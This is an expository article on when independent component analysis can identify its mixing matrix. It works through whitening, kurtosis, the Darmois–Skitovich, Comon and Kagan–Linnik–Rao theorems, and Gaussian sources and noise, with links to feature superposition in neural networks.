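# Identifiability of linear and overcomplete independent component analysis

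## What is independent component analysis, and what would it mean to identify its parts?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for separating measurements into the hidden signals that add up to them. The analyst knows neither the signals nor the proportions in which they mix, and mainly assumes that the signals vary independently of one another. Jeanny Hérault and Christian Jutten introduced the method in the 1980s, and researchers have since applied it to sound recordings, brain signals, photographs and gene chips.

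The usual example, with which Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, begin, is a room with two people speaking and two microphones. Each microphone picks up both voices, in proportions that depend on how far it stands from each speaker. If s₁ and s₂ are the amplitudes of the two voices at some instant, the two readings are

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂
x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

These equations leave out the echoes and time delays of real rooms. Anyone who knew the four coefficients could solve the equations for the voices, and ICA is used when they are unknown.

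In general there are d measurements, which form a vector x, and k hidden signals or *sources*, which form a vector s. The model is

x = As = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₖaₖ,

where A is a d-by-k *mixing matrix* with columns a₁ to aₖ. Each column is a *mixing direction*: it gives the pattern that one source leaves across all the measurements. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, gives a picture of this. If only the first source is active, every pair of microphone readings lies on the line through a₁, and the point slides along that line as the sound gets louder and softer. When there are as many sources as measurements and A is invertible, the problem is *complete*. When there are more sources than measurements, it is *overcomplete*. It does no harm to assume that every source averages zero, since one can subtract the mean from the data first.

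The same equation appears in research on the internals of neural networks. For each input, a layer of a network computes a list of numbers called its *activations*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) models this list as a sum of directions, one for each *feature* of the input, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog" (both examples are from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the notation above, the activations are x, the feature strengths are s and the feature directions are the columns of A.

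A layer may have thousands of dimensions, while the network seems to have learned millions of concepts. The *superposition* hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. As a result, the features interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, reading off the first gives 1.31 instead of 1. This interference is tolerable when few features are active at once. To find the directions in a trained network, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them.

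Are the directions in such a dictionary the right ones? Elhage and colleagues remark that cat and car seem to be features, while cat+car and cat−car seem to be mixtures of features. The equation x = As gives no reason for this preference, because

s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ = ½(s₁ + s₂)(a₁ + a₂) + ½(s₁ − s₂)(a₁ − a₂).

The right-hand side has the same form as the left, with "cat+car" and "cat−car" as the sources. Only the statistics of the sources can give a reason to prefer one description over the other.

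### What no method can recover

Some ambiguity remains whatever the statistics are. Take any permutation matrix P, which reorders a list, and any diagonal matrix Λ with non-zero entries, which rescales each item in it. Then, as Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, writes out,

x = As = (APΛ)(Λ⁻¹P⁻¹s).

The first bracket is another mixing matrix. The second is another source vector, and its entries are still independent because reordering variables and rescaling each one separately creates no dependence. Both descriptions give the same x, so no amount of data can distinguish them. For example, doubling a₁ and halving s₁ leaves the microphone recordings unchanged, and so does flipping the sign of both.

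Researchers usually give every source a variance of 1, which fixes the scale but not the sign. In Hyvärinen and Oja's demonstration, the two recovered signals are upside down, which they rightly treat as unimportant. Losing the sign and original scale is also a minor problem for features, but ICA alone cannot determine whether a direction points towards "written in French" or away from it, or compare the strengths of different features.

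We also set aside the case where two columns of A are parallel. The two sources then move the measurements along the same line, so we can merge them into one source without changing x, and we count two features that share a direction as one.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) defines identifiability in terms of equivalence. Any two models that produce the same distribution of x must be the same up to an agreed list of harmless changes. For linear ICA, these are changes of order, scale and sign. So A is identifiable if, whenever another matrix B and another vector r of independent sources give Br the same distribution as As, B equals APΛ for some P and Λ. Exact versions of the definition also restrict which alternatives count. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) allows B no more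 columns than A, and requires r to have as many Gaussian entries as s. "Distribution" here means the exact probability law of x, which an analyst would know only after seeing infinitely many samples.

### What the covariance settles

The covariance matrix of x is the natural starting point. It records the variance of each measurement and how each pair of measurements varies together. These are *second-order* statistics because they involve products of at most two variables. If the sources are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance of x is AAᵀ.

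How much of A does this reveal? Any square matrix factors as A = UDVᵀ, where U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and D stretches along the axes. Multiplying out,

AAᵀ = UDVᵀVDUᵀ = UD²Uᵀ.

The eigenvectors of the covariance give U, and the square roots of its eigenvalues give D. The covariance does not constrain V, which has canceled out of it.

*Whitening* uses up this information. It replaces x by z = D⁻¹Uᵀx, whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Substituting the model gives z = Vᵀs, so the whitened data are the sources after an unknown rotation. A general d-by-d matrix has d² free numbers and a rotation has d(d−1)/2, which is why Hyvärinen and Oja say that whitening solves half of the problem. Whitening reduces four unknowns to a single angle for two microphones, and a million unknowns to 499,500 for a thousand measurements.

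More second-order statistics will not help with the other half, because white data stays white when rotated. In Hyvärinen and Oja's example, the mixing directions are a₁ = (2, 2) and a₂ = (3, 1), and the covariance matrix has 13 and 5 on its diagonal and 7 off it. Replacing these directions with (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₁ − a₂)/√2, which are about (3.54, 2.12) and (−0.71, 0.71), gives the same covariance matrix. The new directions are the cat+car and cat−car directions again, and covariance cannot distinguish them from the true ones.

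Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for summarising data by a few directions, stops here. It returns the eigenvectors of the covariance, starting with the direction of largest variance, then the direction of largest variance perpendicular to it, and so on. In the example, the first principal component points about 30 degrees above the horizontal, between the mixing directions at 45 and about 18 degrees. The second is perpendicular to the first and further from both mixing directions. Because principal components are always perpendicular, PCA cannot recover both mixing directions unless they are perpendicular too.

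Whitening achieves less in the overcomplete case. The whitened mixing matrix still has d rows and k columns. Its rows are perpendicular, but its k columns cannot all be perpendicular because they lie in only d dimensions. More than a rotation therefore remains to be found.

### Independence is more than a lack of correlation

Two variables s₁ and s₂ are *uncorrelated* if the average of their product equals the product of their averages. They are *independent* if knowing one gives no information about the other, which means their joint probability density factors as p(s₁, s₂) = p₁(s₁)p₂(s₂). Independence is a much stronger condition because, writing E for the average over the distribution, it implies that E[f(s₁)g(s₂)] = E[f(s₁)]E[g(s₂)] for every pair of functions f and g, while uncorrelatedness requires this only for the variables themselves.

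Two coin flips can produce variables that are uncorrelated but not independent. Let s₁ and s₂ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently, and let y₁ be half their sum and y₂ half their difference. The pair (y₁, y₂) is then equally likely to be (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) or (−1, 0). Hyvärinen and Oja use this example to distinguish the two properties. Both variables average zero and their product is always zero, so they are uncorrelated. They are not independent, because y₂ must be 0 whenever y₁ is 1. Independence would also require the average of y₁²y₂² to equal the product of the averages of y₁² and y₂², but the former is 0 and the latter is ¼.

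Apart from scale, y₁ and y₂ are the coin flips rotated by 45 degrees. So in this example independence distinguishes the true sources from their sum and difference, which covariance cannot do.

Independence does not always identify the sources. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent Gaussian variables (the bell curve) with mean zero and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the cloud of points therefore leaves its distribution unchanged, and the sum and difference of s₁ and s₂ are also independent. This symmetry is the obstacle behind Comon's 1994 theorem on which sources determine the mixing matrix.

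### Characteristic functions, cumulants and kurtosis

To go beyond the covariance, we need to describe the whole distribution. The most convenient description for sums is the *characteristic function*. For a single variable X, it is φ(t) = E[exp(itX)], where i is the square root of −1. It exists for every distribution, even one with no finite variance, and it determines the distribution completely. For a random vector x, t is also a vector and tᵀx replaces tX.

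The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions, so its logarithm is a sum. Applied to x = As, this gives

log φₓ(t) = log φ₁(a₁ᵀt) + … + log φₖ(aₖᵀt),

where φⱼ is the characteristic function of source j. (The formula holds near t = 0. Further out φ may be zero and have no logarithm.) On the left is a function of d variables that one could in principle learn from the data. On the right is a sum of k pieces, each of which changes only along its own mixing direction. Identifying A amounts to asking whether the function on the left splits into such pieces in only one way. For a Gaussian source with variance σ² and mean zero, the piece is the quadratic −σ²(aⱼᵀt)²/2, and a sum of squares generally splits into other squares in many ways.

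*Cumulants* are the coefficients in the power series of log φ around zero:

log φ(t) = κ₁(it) + κ₂(it)²/2! + κ₃(it)³/3! + κ₄(it)⁴/4! + …

The cumulant of order m exists if the moment of order m does. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance, the third is E[(X − κ₁)³], and the fourth is E[(X − κ₁)⁴] − 3κ₂². They are useful here because the cumulants of independent variables add, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its cumulant of order m by cᵐ. A Gaussian's cumulants above the second are zero because its log φ is quadratic.

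The fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance is the *excess kurtosis*, a number that does not depend on scale. Forré gives its value for several standard distributions:

| Distribution | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Fair coin, +1 or −1 | −2 |
| Uniform on an interval | −1.2 |
| Gaussian | 0 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, exponential tails) | 3 |
| ±a with probability p each, otherwise 0 | (1 − 6p)/2p |

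Sources with positive excess kurtosis are called *super-Gaussian*, and those with negative excess kurtosis are called *sub-Gaussian*. (Elsewhere in statistics, "sub-Gaussian" refers to light tails, which is a different property.) The last row is a crude model of a sparse feature. If the feature is zero on 99% of inputs, p is 0.005 and the excess kurtosis is 97, very far from Gaussian. At p = 1/6 the excess kurtosis is exactly zero, as it is for every Gaussian, even though a variable with three possible values is not Gaussian.

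For the coin flips, kurtosis is enough to detect the rotation. Each flip has excess kurtosis −2, while their sum takes the values 2, 0 and −2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼ and has excess kurtosis −1. After scaling to variance 1, the kurtosis varies with the angle of rotation but the covariance does not. Cumulant tensors, which collect the joint cumulants of all the measurements, extend this idea to many dimensions.

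### Four questions that are easy to run together

ICA can "work" on a dataset in several senses, and it can succeed in one while failing in another.

A is identifiable in the strict sense if the exact distribution of x determines it up to order, scale and sign. This definition assumes unlimited data and computing time.

Knowing A is not always enough to recover the sources. In the complete case it is, since s = A⁻¹x. In the pentagon example, two readings give only two equations for five unknown strengths, so many different combinations of strengths fit. Wang and Seigal note that with more sources than measurements, one can no longer recover the sources by inverting A, but may still recover A. In the study of neural networks, this means one could know the features' directions without knowing which features are active on a given input.

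Uniqueness does not guarantee that an algorithm can find A in reasonable time from a finite number of samples, n. Shlens points out that even in the complete case, the search for the last rotation can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and that some of the quantities one would like to optimise are very hard to estimate from finite data.

Finally, the sources may not be independent, or the mixing may not be linear. An ICA program still returns directions in these cases. Hyvärinen and Oja describe them as the directions along which the data look least Gaussian, which may be interesting but need not correspond to any source. Shlens calls applying ICA to such data "a gamble with no guarantees". If the sources are voices, one can at least listen to the result. The features of a trained network are usually unknown, as Shi and colleagues note, so there is seldom anything to check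 the recovered directions against, and trusting them depends much more on whether the assumptions are true.

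## Why do non-Gaussian sources determine the mixing matrix?

Two independent Gaussian variables stay independent when rotated, and no other distribution has this property. Two coin flips, for example, become dependent. Mark Kac in 1939 and Sergei Bernstein in 1941 each proved the simplest case: if s₁ and s₂ are independent, and s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ are also independent, then s₁ and s₂ are Gaussian. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, trace the question of which distributions have this property to James Clerk Maxwell's 19th-century work on the velocities of molecules.

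In 1953 Georges Darmois and Vladimir Skitovich independently extended the result to any number of variables and any weights. Let s₁, …, sₖ be independent, and form two linear combinations of them:

L₁ = α₁s₁ + … + αₖsₖ
L₂ = β₁s₁ + … + βₖsₖ

The Darmois–Skitovich theorem states that if L₁ and L₂ are independent, then every sⱼ with αⱼβⱼ ≠ 0 is Gaussian, where a constant counts as a Gaussian with variance zero. The variables need not have a density, a variance or even a mean. The theorem does not restrict a variable that enters only one of the combinations. For example, s₁ + s₂ is independent of s₃ whatever the three distributions are.

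### From independence to a polynomial

The proof is easiest to follow for the sum and difference of two variables. Write ψ₁ and ψ₂ for the logarithms of the characteristic functions of s₁ and s₂, and f and g for those of s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂. If the sum and difference are independent, their joint characteristic function is a product, and taking logarithms gives

ψ₁(t₁ + t₂) + ψ₂(t₁ − t₂) = f(t₁) + g(t₂)

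for all t₁ and t₂ near zero. This is a strong condition, because a function of t₁ + t₂ does not usually split into a part for t₁ and a part for t₂.

Now increase t₁ and t₂ by the same amount h and subtract the old equation from the new one. The difference t₁ − t₂ has not changed, so ψ₂ cancels:

ψ₁(t₁ + t₂ + 2h) − ψ₁(t₁ + t₂) = [f(t₁ + h) − f(t₁)] + [g(t₂ + h) − g(t₂)].

Changing t₁ alone and subtracting again removes the g terms, and then changing t₂ alone and subtracting removes the f terms. The right-hand side is now zero, and the left-hand side is a third difference of ψ₁. Quadratics have zero third differences. For example, the squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 have first differences 1, 3, 5, 7, second differences 2, 2, 2 and third differences 0, 0. Conversely, a continuous function whose third differences are zero for all small steps is a polynomial of degree at most two. So ψ₁ is at most quadratic,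 which makes s₁ Gaussian, and the same argument works for s₂.

For a smooth function the converse is simple, because dividing the differences by the step sizes and letting the steps shrink shows that the third derivative is zero. But a characteristic function need not be smooth, since the variable may have no moments. Forré deals with this by averaging ψ₁ over short intervals. The average of a continuous function is differentiable, and because the differences vanish, ψ₁ is a combination of its own repeated averages, so it is also differentiable. Repeating the argument gives as many derivatives as the proof needs. The steps must be allowed to vary, because sin(2πt) has zero differences at step 1 but is not a polynomial.

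With k variables and general weights, the equation becomes

ψ₁(α₁t₁ + β₁t₂) + … + ψₖ(αₖt₁ + βₖt₂) = f(t₁) + g(t₂).

If a variable has zero weight in one combination, its term depends on t₁ alone or t₂ alone and can move to the right-hand side. To isolate ψⱼ from the remaining terms, we eliminate each other ψₗ in turn by shifting (t₁, t₂) by (βₗh, −αₗh) and subtracting the unshifted equation. The shift leaves αₗt₁ + βₗt₂ unchanged, so ψₗ cancels. The argument of ψⱼ changes by (αⱼβₗ − βⱼαₗ)h, which is nonzero unless the two variables have proportional weights. At most k − 1 such differences remove the other variables, and two more remove f and g. The repeated difference of ψⱼ, of order at most k + 1, is therefore zero, so ψⱼ is a polynomial of degree at most k.

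### Why the degree cannot exceed two

For ten variables, the argument so far allows polynomials of degree ten. Józef Marcinkiewicz's 1939 theorem rules out degrees above two, because it shows that if the characteristic function of a variable X equals exp(q(t)) near zero, where q is a polynomial, then X is Gaussian or constant.

Forré's proof extends φ(t) = E[exp(itX)] to complex numbers t + iy, which is legitimate here because exp(q) makes sense for every complex number. The size of exp(itX) is always 1, so

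|φ(t + iy)| = |E[exp(itX) exp(−yX)]| ≤ E[exp(−yX)] = φ(iy).

Along any horizontal line in the complex plane, |φ| is largest where the line crosses the imaginary axis. If q has degree m, its leading term dominates far from the origin, so |exp(q)| grows fastest along m equally spaced directions. Each of these directions must point straight up or straight down, because otherwise |φ| would eventually be larger along it than at the point of the same height on the imaginary axis, which is nearer the origin. There are only two vertical directions, so m is at most two.

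The remaining case is two variables with proportional weights. Suppose s₁ and s₂ enter L₁ as s₁ + s₂ and L₂ as 3(s₁ + s₂). Any shift that cancels one also cancels the other, so we treat s₁ + s₂ as a single variable, which the argument above shows to be Gaussian. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if a sum of independent variables is Gaussian, so is each of them. Hence s₁ and s₂ are both Gaussian, which completes the proof. This is consistent with the central limit theorem, by which sums of many non-Gaussian variables approach a Gaussian. Pavan and Miranda point out that the central limit theorem concerns a limit, while Cramér's theorem concerns an exact distribution. For example, the sum of a thousand independent uniform variables is very close to Gaussian but not exactly Gaussian.

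The Darmois–Skitovich theorem follows mainly from the theorems of Marcinkiewicz and Cramér. *Cumulants in noncommutative probability II. Generalized Gaussian random variables* proves that these two theorems together imply it even in a much more general setting, where random variables need not commute. Other authors have extended the theorem to random weights, to some dependent variables and to variables with values in groups, according to the survey in *A Group Analogue of the Ghurye--Olkin--Ibragimov Theorem* (2026). The theorem fails in general in free probability, a theory of non-commuting variables with its own notion of independence.

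### Comon's theorem

In the 1980s, engineers were already separating signals by looking for outputs that were independent of each other. According to Pavan and Miranda, nobody at first had a rigorous explanation of why this seemed to work. Comon (1994) gave one in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, relying mainly on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Comon's theorem covers the complete case, in which A is square and invertible. If the sources are independent, none is constant and at most one is Gaussian, then the distribution of x determines A up to the order, scale and sign of its columns.

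Suppose that the measurements x = As can also be written as x = Br, where B, like A, is invertible and the entries of r are independent. Then r = Ms with M = B⁻¹A, so each entry of r is a linear combination of the true sources. We need to show that each entry of r contains only one source.

Suppose for now that all variances are finite, and scale them to 1. The covariance of r is then MMᵀ, and it must be the identity, so M is an orthogonal matrix: its rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of its columns. If every column of M has a single non-zero entry, M is a signed permutation, which only reorders the sources and flips some signs. Otherwise some column j has at least two non-zero entries, say in rows 1 and 2. These rows are perpendicular, so

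M₁₁M₂₁ + M₁₂M₂₂ + … + M₁ₖM₂ₖ = 0.

The term for column j is not zero, so at least one other term must be non-zero to cancel it. Therefore, if an orthogonal matrix puts one source into two outputs, it must also put a second source into the same two outputs. Since r₁ and r₂ are independent, both of these sources must be Gaussian by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which contradicts the assumption that at most one source is Gaussian.

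A single Gaussian source does not prevent the mixing matrix from being identified. Spreading it over two outputs would correlate them, and the only way to cancel the correlation is to spread another source over the same outputs. The outputs are then dependent if the other source is non-Gaussian, but a suitable mixture makes them independent if it is Gaussian too. Two Gaussian sources of equal variance can be rotated into each other without changing the others, so the theorem cannot allow more than one Gaussian source. Even with several, the directions of the non-Gaussian sources are still determined.

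Forré's version of the proof drops the assumption of finite variance, which was only a convenience. The theorem therefore also applies to sources such as Cauchy variables, whose tails are so heavy that they have no finite variance and the data cannot be whitened. The proof also assumes nothing about the rival sources r except that they are independent. So if the true sources meet the condition, an analyst can rule out a wrong solution without checking how many of the recovered signals are Gaussian.

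The proof also compares only two outputs at a time. In general, pairwise independence is weaker than full independence. For example, two fair coin flips with values +1 and −1 and their product are pairwise independent, but any two of them determine the third. Under Comon's conditions, however, if every pair of outputs is independent, the outputs are the sources and are therefore mutually independent. An algorithm can therefore work on one pair at a time.

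The argument requires both invertibility and linearity. When there are more sources than measurements, B has no inverse, so the derivation fails at r = B⁻¹As. If the mixing may be nonlinear, independence is little evidence that the sources have been recovered, because replacing each measurement with its percentile given the earlier ones turns any continuous data into independent variables. Gresele and colleagues note that these variables are generally still mixtures of the true sources.

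### Two uniform sources rotated by 45 degrees

Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives them variance 1. Plotted against each other, they fill a square. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2
y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The square now stands on a corner. The largest possible value of y₁ is √6, about 2.45, and when y₁ is close to that, y₂ has to be close to zero, so the outputs are dependent. They are still uncorrelated, because E[y₁y₂] = ½(E[s₁²] − E[s₂²]) = 0.

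Fourth-order statistics detect the dependence. The fourth moment of each source is 9/5, and so

E[y₁²y₂²] = ¼E[(s₁² − s₂²)²] = ¼(1.8 − 2 + 1.8) = 0.4.

Independence would require E[y₁²]E[y₂²] = 1. At the same time the outputs have become more Gaussian. Because fourth cumulants add, with each weight of 1/√2 raised to the fourth power, the excess kurtosis of y₁ is ¼(−1.2) + ¼(−1.2) = −0.6. The same calculation for other angles gives:

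| Rotation | Excess kurtosis of each output | E[y₁²y₂²] |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.2 | 1 |
| 15° | −1.05 | 0.85 |
| 30° | −0.75 | 0.55 |
| 45° | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 90° | −1.2 | 1 |

A rotation of 90 degrees swaps the sources and flips the sign of one. At every angle between 0 and 90 degrees, the loss of kurtosis equals the departure from independence.

Pavan and Miranda plot 1,000 samples of a mixture like this. After whitening, the uniform sources form a tilted square, and the tilt shows which rotation would align it with the axes. With two Gaussian sources, the cloud is round and looks the same after any rotation.

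### Kurtosis as a contrast function

The table suggests whitening the data, then looking for the direction in which they are least Gaussian. A more general reason to expect this to work comes from *mutual information*, a standard measure of dependence that is zero only when the variables are independent. Cardoso (2003), in *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis*, showed that under linear transformations mutual information splits into a term for correlation and a term for non-Gaussianity. Rotating whitened data never introduces correlation, so a rotation that makes the outputs less dependent must make them less Gaussian overall.

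A quantity that one optimises in order to find the sources is called a *contrast function*. Absolute excess kurtosis is one of the simplest, and Forré gives a short proof that it works. Suppose the sources have mean zero, variance 1 and finite fourth moments, and let κⱼ now stand for the excess kurtosis of source j. Whitened data have the form z = Vᵀs, where V is a rotation. For any direction u of length 1, the projection uᵀz equals wᵀs, where w = Vu also has length 1. Trying every direction u in the data therefore amounts to trying every set of weights w on the sources. Because fourth cumulants add,

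kurt(wᵀs) = w₁⁴κ₁ + … + wₖ⁴κₖ.

Let K be the largest of the absolute values |κⱼ|. Then

|kurt(wᵀs)| ≤ K(w₁⁴ + … + wₖ⁴) ≤ K(w₁² + … + wₖ²)² = K.

Expanding the square gives the fourth powers plus cross terms such as 2w₁²w₂², so if K is not zero, the second inequality is an equality only when all the cross terms are zero. This happens only when w has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes wᵀs one of the sources or its negative. The maximum is K, and only the directions of the sources with the largest absolute kurtosis reach it.

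The method finds the next source by searching the directions perpendicular to those already found. The earlier sources have weight zero in these directions, so the same proof applies. The last source requires no search because only one direction is left. The method therefore recovers all the sources as long as at most one has zero kurtosis, a condition with the same form as Comon's.

The formula also shows how quickly mixing reduces excess kurtosis. If k sources with the same excess kurtosis κ are mixed with equal weights 1/√k, the mixture has excess kurtosis κ/k. For example, mixing 100 Laplace sources, each with excess kurtosis 3, gives an excess kurtosis of 0.03. With exact distributions, that is still enough to tell a good direction from a bad one, but such small differences are much harder to measure from samples.

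### Non-Gaussian sources with zero kurtosis

The three-valued distribution introduced earlier (±a with probability p each, otherwise 0) is non-Gaussian but has zero excess kurtosis at p = 1/6. With a = √3, its variance is 1 and its fourth moment is 3, the same as for a standard Gaussian. If the variable represents a feature, that feature is active on a third of inputs, with either sign and always at the same strength.

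If two sources both follow this law, every direction in the whitened data has zero kurtosis, so maximising kurtosis cannot recover the sources. The test that detected the rotation of the uniform sources also fails, because at 45 degrees E[y₁²y₂²] = ¼(3 − 2 + 3) = 1, the same value as for independent outputs. The distribution of x still determines A by Comon's theorem, because the sources are independent and neither is Gaussian.

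The distribution of the outputs shows that the 45-degree rotation is wrong, because the outputs are dependent. The largest value of y₁ is √6, which occurs only when both sources equal √3, with probability 1/36. In that case y₂ is 0. But y₂ is 0 only half the time overall, so if the outputs were independent, y₁ = √6 and y₂ = 0 would occur together with probability 1/72, not 1/36. Sixth-order moments also show the dependence, since E[y₁⁴y₂²] is 1.5 and independence would require 3.

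When a source's fourth cumulant is zero, a lower-order cumulant is sometimes enough. A source that is either on or off, at one fixed strength, has zero excess kurtosis if it is on about 21% of the time. But its distribution is skewed, so its third cumulant is not zero, and a method based on third cumulants can use that. This doesn't help with the symmetric three-valued law, since all its odd moments are zero.

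However high the order at which a cumulant method stops, it cannot distinguish some non-Gaussian sources from Gaussian ones. For any m, Gauss–Hermite quadrature gives a distribution on m points with the same first 2m − 1 moments as a standard Gaussian; the three-valued law above is the case m = 3. Comon's theorem still covers these sources because its proof uses the whole characteristic function.

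## What can be recovered when several sources are Gaussian?

When two or more sources are Gaussian, the distribution of x determines only part of A. Abram Kagan, Yuri Linnik and C. Radhakrishna Rao established which part in a 1973 monograph. Their theorem compares two descriptions of the same data, column by column.

Suppose As and Br have the same distribution, where the entries of s are independent and not constant, and so are the entries of r. Neither A nor B has a zero column or two parallel columns. The two matrices may have different numbers of columns, and either may have more columns than rows. The Kagan–Linnik–Rao theorem, in the form that Forré gives it, leaves two possibilities for each column b of B:

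- b is a multiple of a column of A, and the two matching sources are either both Gaussian or both non-Gaussian.
- b is not a multiple of any column of A, and its source is Gaussian.

The proof takes repeated differences of the logarithms of the two characteristic functions, as in the Darmois–Skitovich proof, to cancel the terms for all columns not parallel to b. If b is parallel to no column of A, only b's term is left. That term must be a polynomial, so b's source is Gaussian by Marcinkiewicz's theorem. If b is parallel to a column of A, the terms for the two parallel columns differ by a polynomial, so either both sources are Gaussian or neither is.

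It follows that only the directions of Gaussian sources can differ between descriptions of the data. Wang and Seigal use a shorter form of the theorem: if we write x as A₁s₁ + A₂s₂, with the non-Gaussian sources in s₁ and the Gaussian ones in s₂, then A₁ is unique up to the order and scale of its columns. This also holds in the overcomplete case, where even a single Gaussian source may have an undetermined direction.

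*Beyond Comon's Identifiability Theorem for Independent Component Analysis* (2002) proves that minimising mutual information can always separate all the non-Gaussian sources, however many sources are Gaussian. In *Subspace identification through blind source separation*, Grosse-Wentrup and Buss (2006) prove that the non-Gaussian sources are the only ones that algorithms of this type reconstruct consistently from different starting points. An analyst can therefore run the algorithm several times and keep the components that recur.

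### Two Laplace and two Gaussian sources

Suppose four measurements are mixtures of four sources, with A invertible and every source scaled to variance 1. Let s₁ and s₂ be Laplace variables, with excess kurtosis 3, and let s₃ and s₄ be Gaussian. After whitening, the four mixing directions are perpendicular. Projecting the data onto a unit direction that gives the sources weights w₁ to w₄ yields a variable with excess kurtosis 3(w₁⁴ + w₂⁴), which reaches its maximum, 3, only along the two Laplace directions. In the plane perpendicular to both, the data have the same Gaussian distribution in every direction.

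The table shows the effect of rotating one pair of sources by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example with uniform sources. Independent outputs would again have E[y₁²y₂²] = 1.

| Pair | Excess kurtosis of each output | E[y₁²y₂²] |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace and Laplace | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Laplace and Gaussian | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Gaussian and Gaussian | 0 | 1 |

Mixing a Laplace source with either kind of source makes the outputs dependent. Mixing the two Gaussian sources leaves no trace in these moments or in any others. For any angle θ, we can replace a₃ and a₄ by

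a₃cos θ + a₄sin θ and −a₃sin θ + a₄cos θ

without changing the distribution of x. Wang and Seigal write out the same kind of replacement for Gaussian sources with unequal variances.

The data determine the plane that a₃ and a₄ span, and the covariance a₃a₃ᵀ + a₄a₄ᵀ that the two sources contribute. If we allow B more columns than A, the data do not determine the number of Gaussian sources. For example, three Gaussian sources of variance ⅔, with directions 120 degrees apart in the whitened plane, produce the same distribution as two of variance 1 with perpendicular directions.

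Risk, Matteson and Ruppert (2015), in *Linear Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Maximum Likelihood*, proved the general version of this example. When an invertible matrix mixes independent non-Gaussian sources with a block of Gaussian ones, the directions and values of the non-Gaussian sources are identifiable, but the individual Gaussian directions are not. The three studied this model because brain-imaging researchers often run PCA before ICA and drop the low-variance directions, which can discard a weak non-Gaussian source along with the noise. Risk and colleagues instead rank components by how non-Gaussian they are, and they found artifacts in a Human Connectome Project brain scan that PCA followed by ICA had missed. For the Gaussian block itself, Woods, Hansen and Strother, in *How Many Separable Sources?*, use PCA, which still describes its covariance.

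With finite data, non-Gaussian sources can be so close to Gaussian that they leave A as undetermined as Gaussian sources do. Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg found that this happens when the sources approach a Gaussian distribution at a rate of 1/√n or faster as the number of samples n grows.

### Gaussian noise

Real measurements usually contain noise, so a more realistic model is x = As + e, where e is Gaussian, independent of s, and has covariance matrix Σ. Any covariance matrix factors as Σ = BBᵀ, so we can write e as Bv, where the entries of v are independent Gaussian variables. The noise is then equivalent to extra Gaussian sources whose mixing directions are the columns of B.

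If the sources in s are non-Gaussian, then by the Kagan–Linnik–Rao theorem the distribution of x determines A up to the order and scale of its columns, whatever Σ is, but leaves B undetermined. If a column of B is parallel to a column of A, we merge the two sources, and the merged source is still non-Gaussian by Cramér's theorem.

However, noise makes the covariance of x equal to AAᵀ + Σ, so whitening the data, the usual first step, no longer turns A into a rotation. A method that whitens and then searches among perpendicular directions can miss the right answer even though it is unique.

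The noise also makes the distributions of the sources ambiguous. For example, a measurement x = s + e could combine a source s, a coin flip with values +1 and −1, with independent Gaussian noise e of variance 1. It could equally be a noiseless measurement of the source s + e. Both sources are non-Gaussian, but the first has excess kurtosis −2 and the second −0.5. To exclude such cases, Forré defines a variable as *Gaussian-free* if it is not the sum of two independent parts, one of them Gaussian with positive variance. The coin flip satisfies this definition, but s + e does not.

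Many common source models are Gaussian-free. Adding Gaussian noise spreads a variable over the whole line, so every variable that is bounded on at least one side is Gaussian-free, including uniform and exponential variables. A variable with a Gaussian part takes each single value with probability zero, so a source that is exactly zero with positive probability is also Gaussian-free, even if its nonzero values are Gaussian. For other distributions, one can check the characteristic function φ, which must satisfy |φ(t)| ≤ exp(−σ²t²/2) if the variable has a Gaussian part of variance σ². The characteristic function of a Laplace variable falls only like 1/t², too slowly to satisfy this bound for any σ² > 0, so the variable has no Gaussian part.

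Forré's theorem then states that if the sources are independent, non-constant and Gaussian-free, and A has full column rank, the distribution of x determines Σ, and determines A and the source distributions up to order, scale and shift. The noise may be correlated across measurements and may be absent from some of them. Unlike Comon's theorem, Forré's also requires the sources in any alternative model of x to be Gaussian-free.

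Full column rank means that no column of A is a linear combination of the others, which requires k ≤ d. A then has a left inverse A⁺, with A⁺A = I. Applying A⁺ to the data gives s + A⁺e, which is each source separately plus Gaussian noise. Two descriptions of the same data can therefore differ in a source only by a Gaussian part, and they cannot differ when the sources are Gaussian-free. In the overcomplete case A has no left inverse, so this argument fails, although the directions are still determined.

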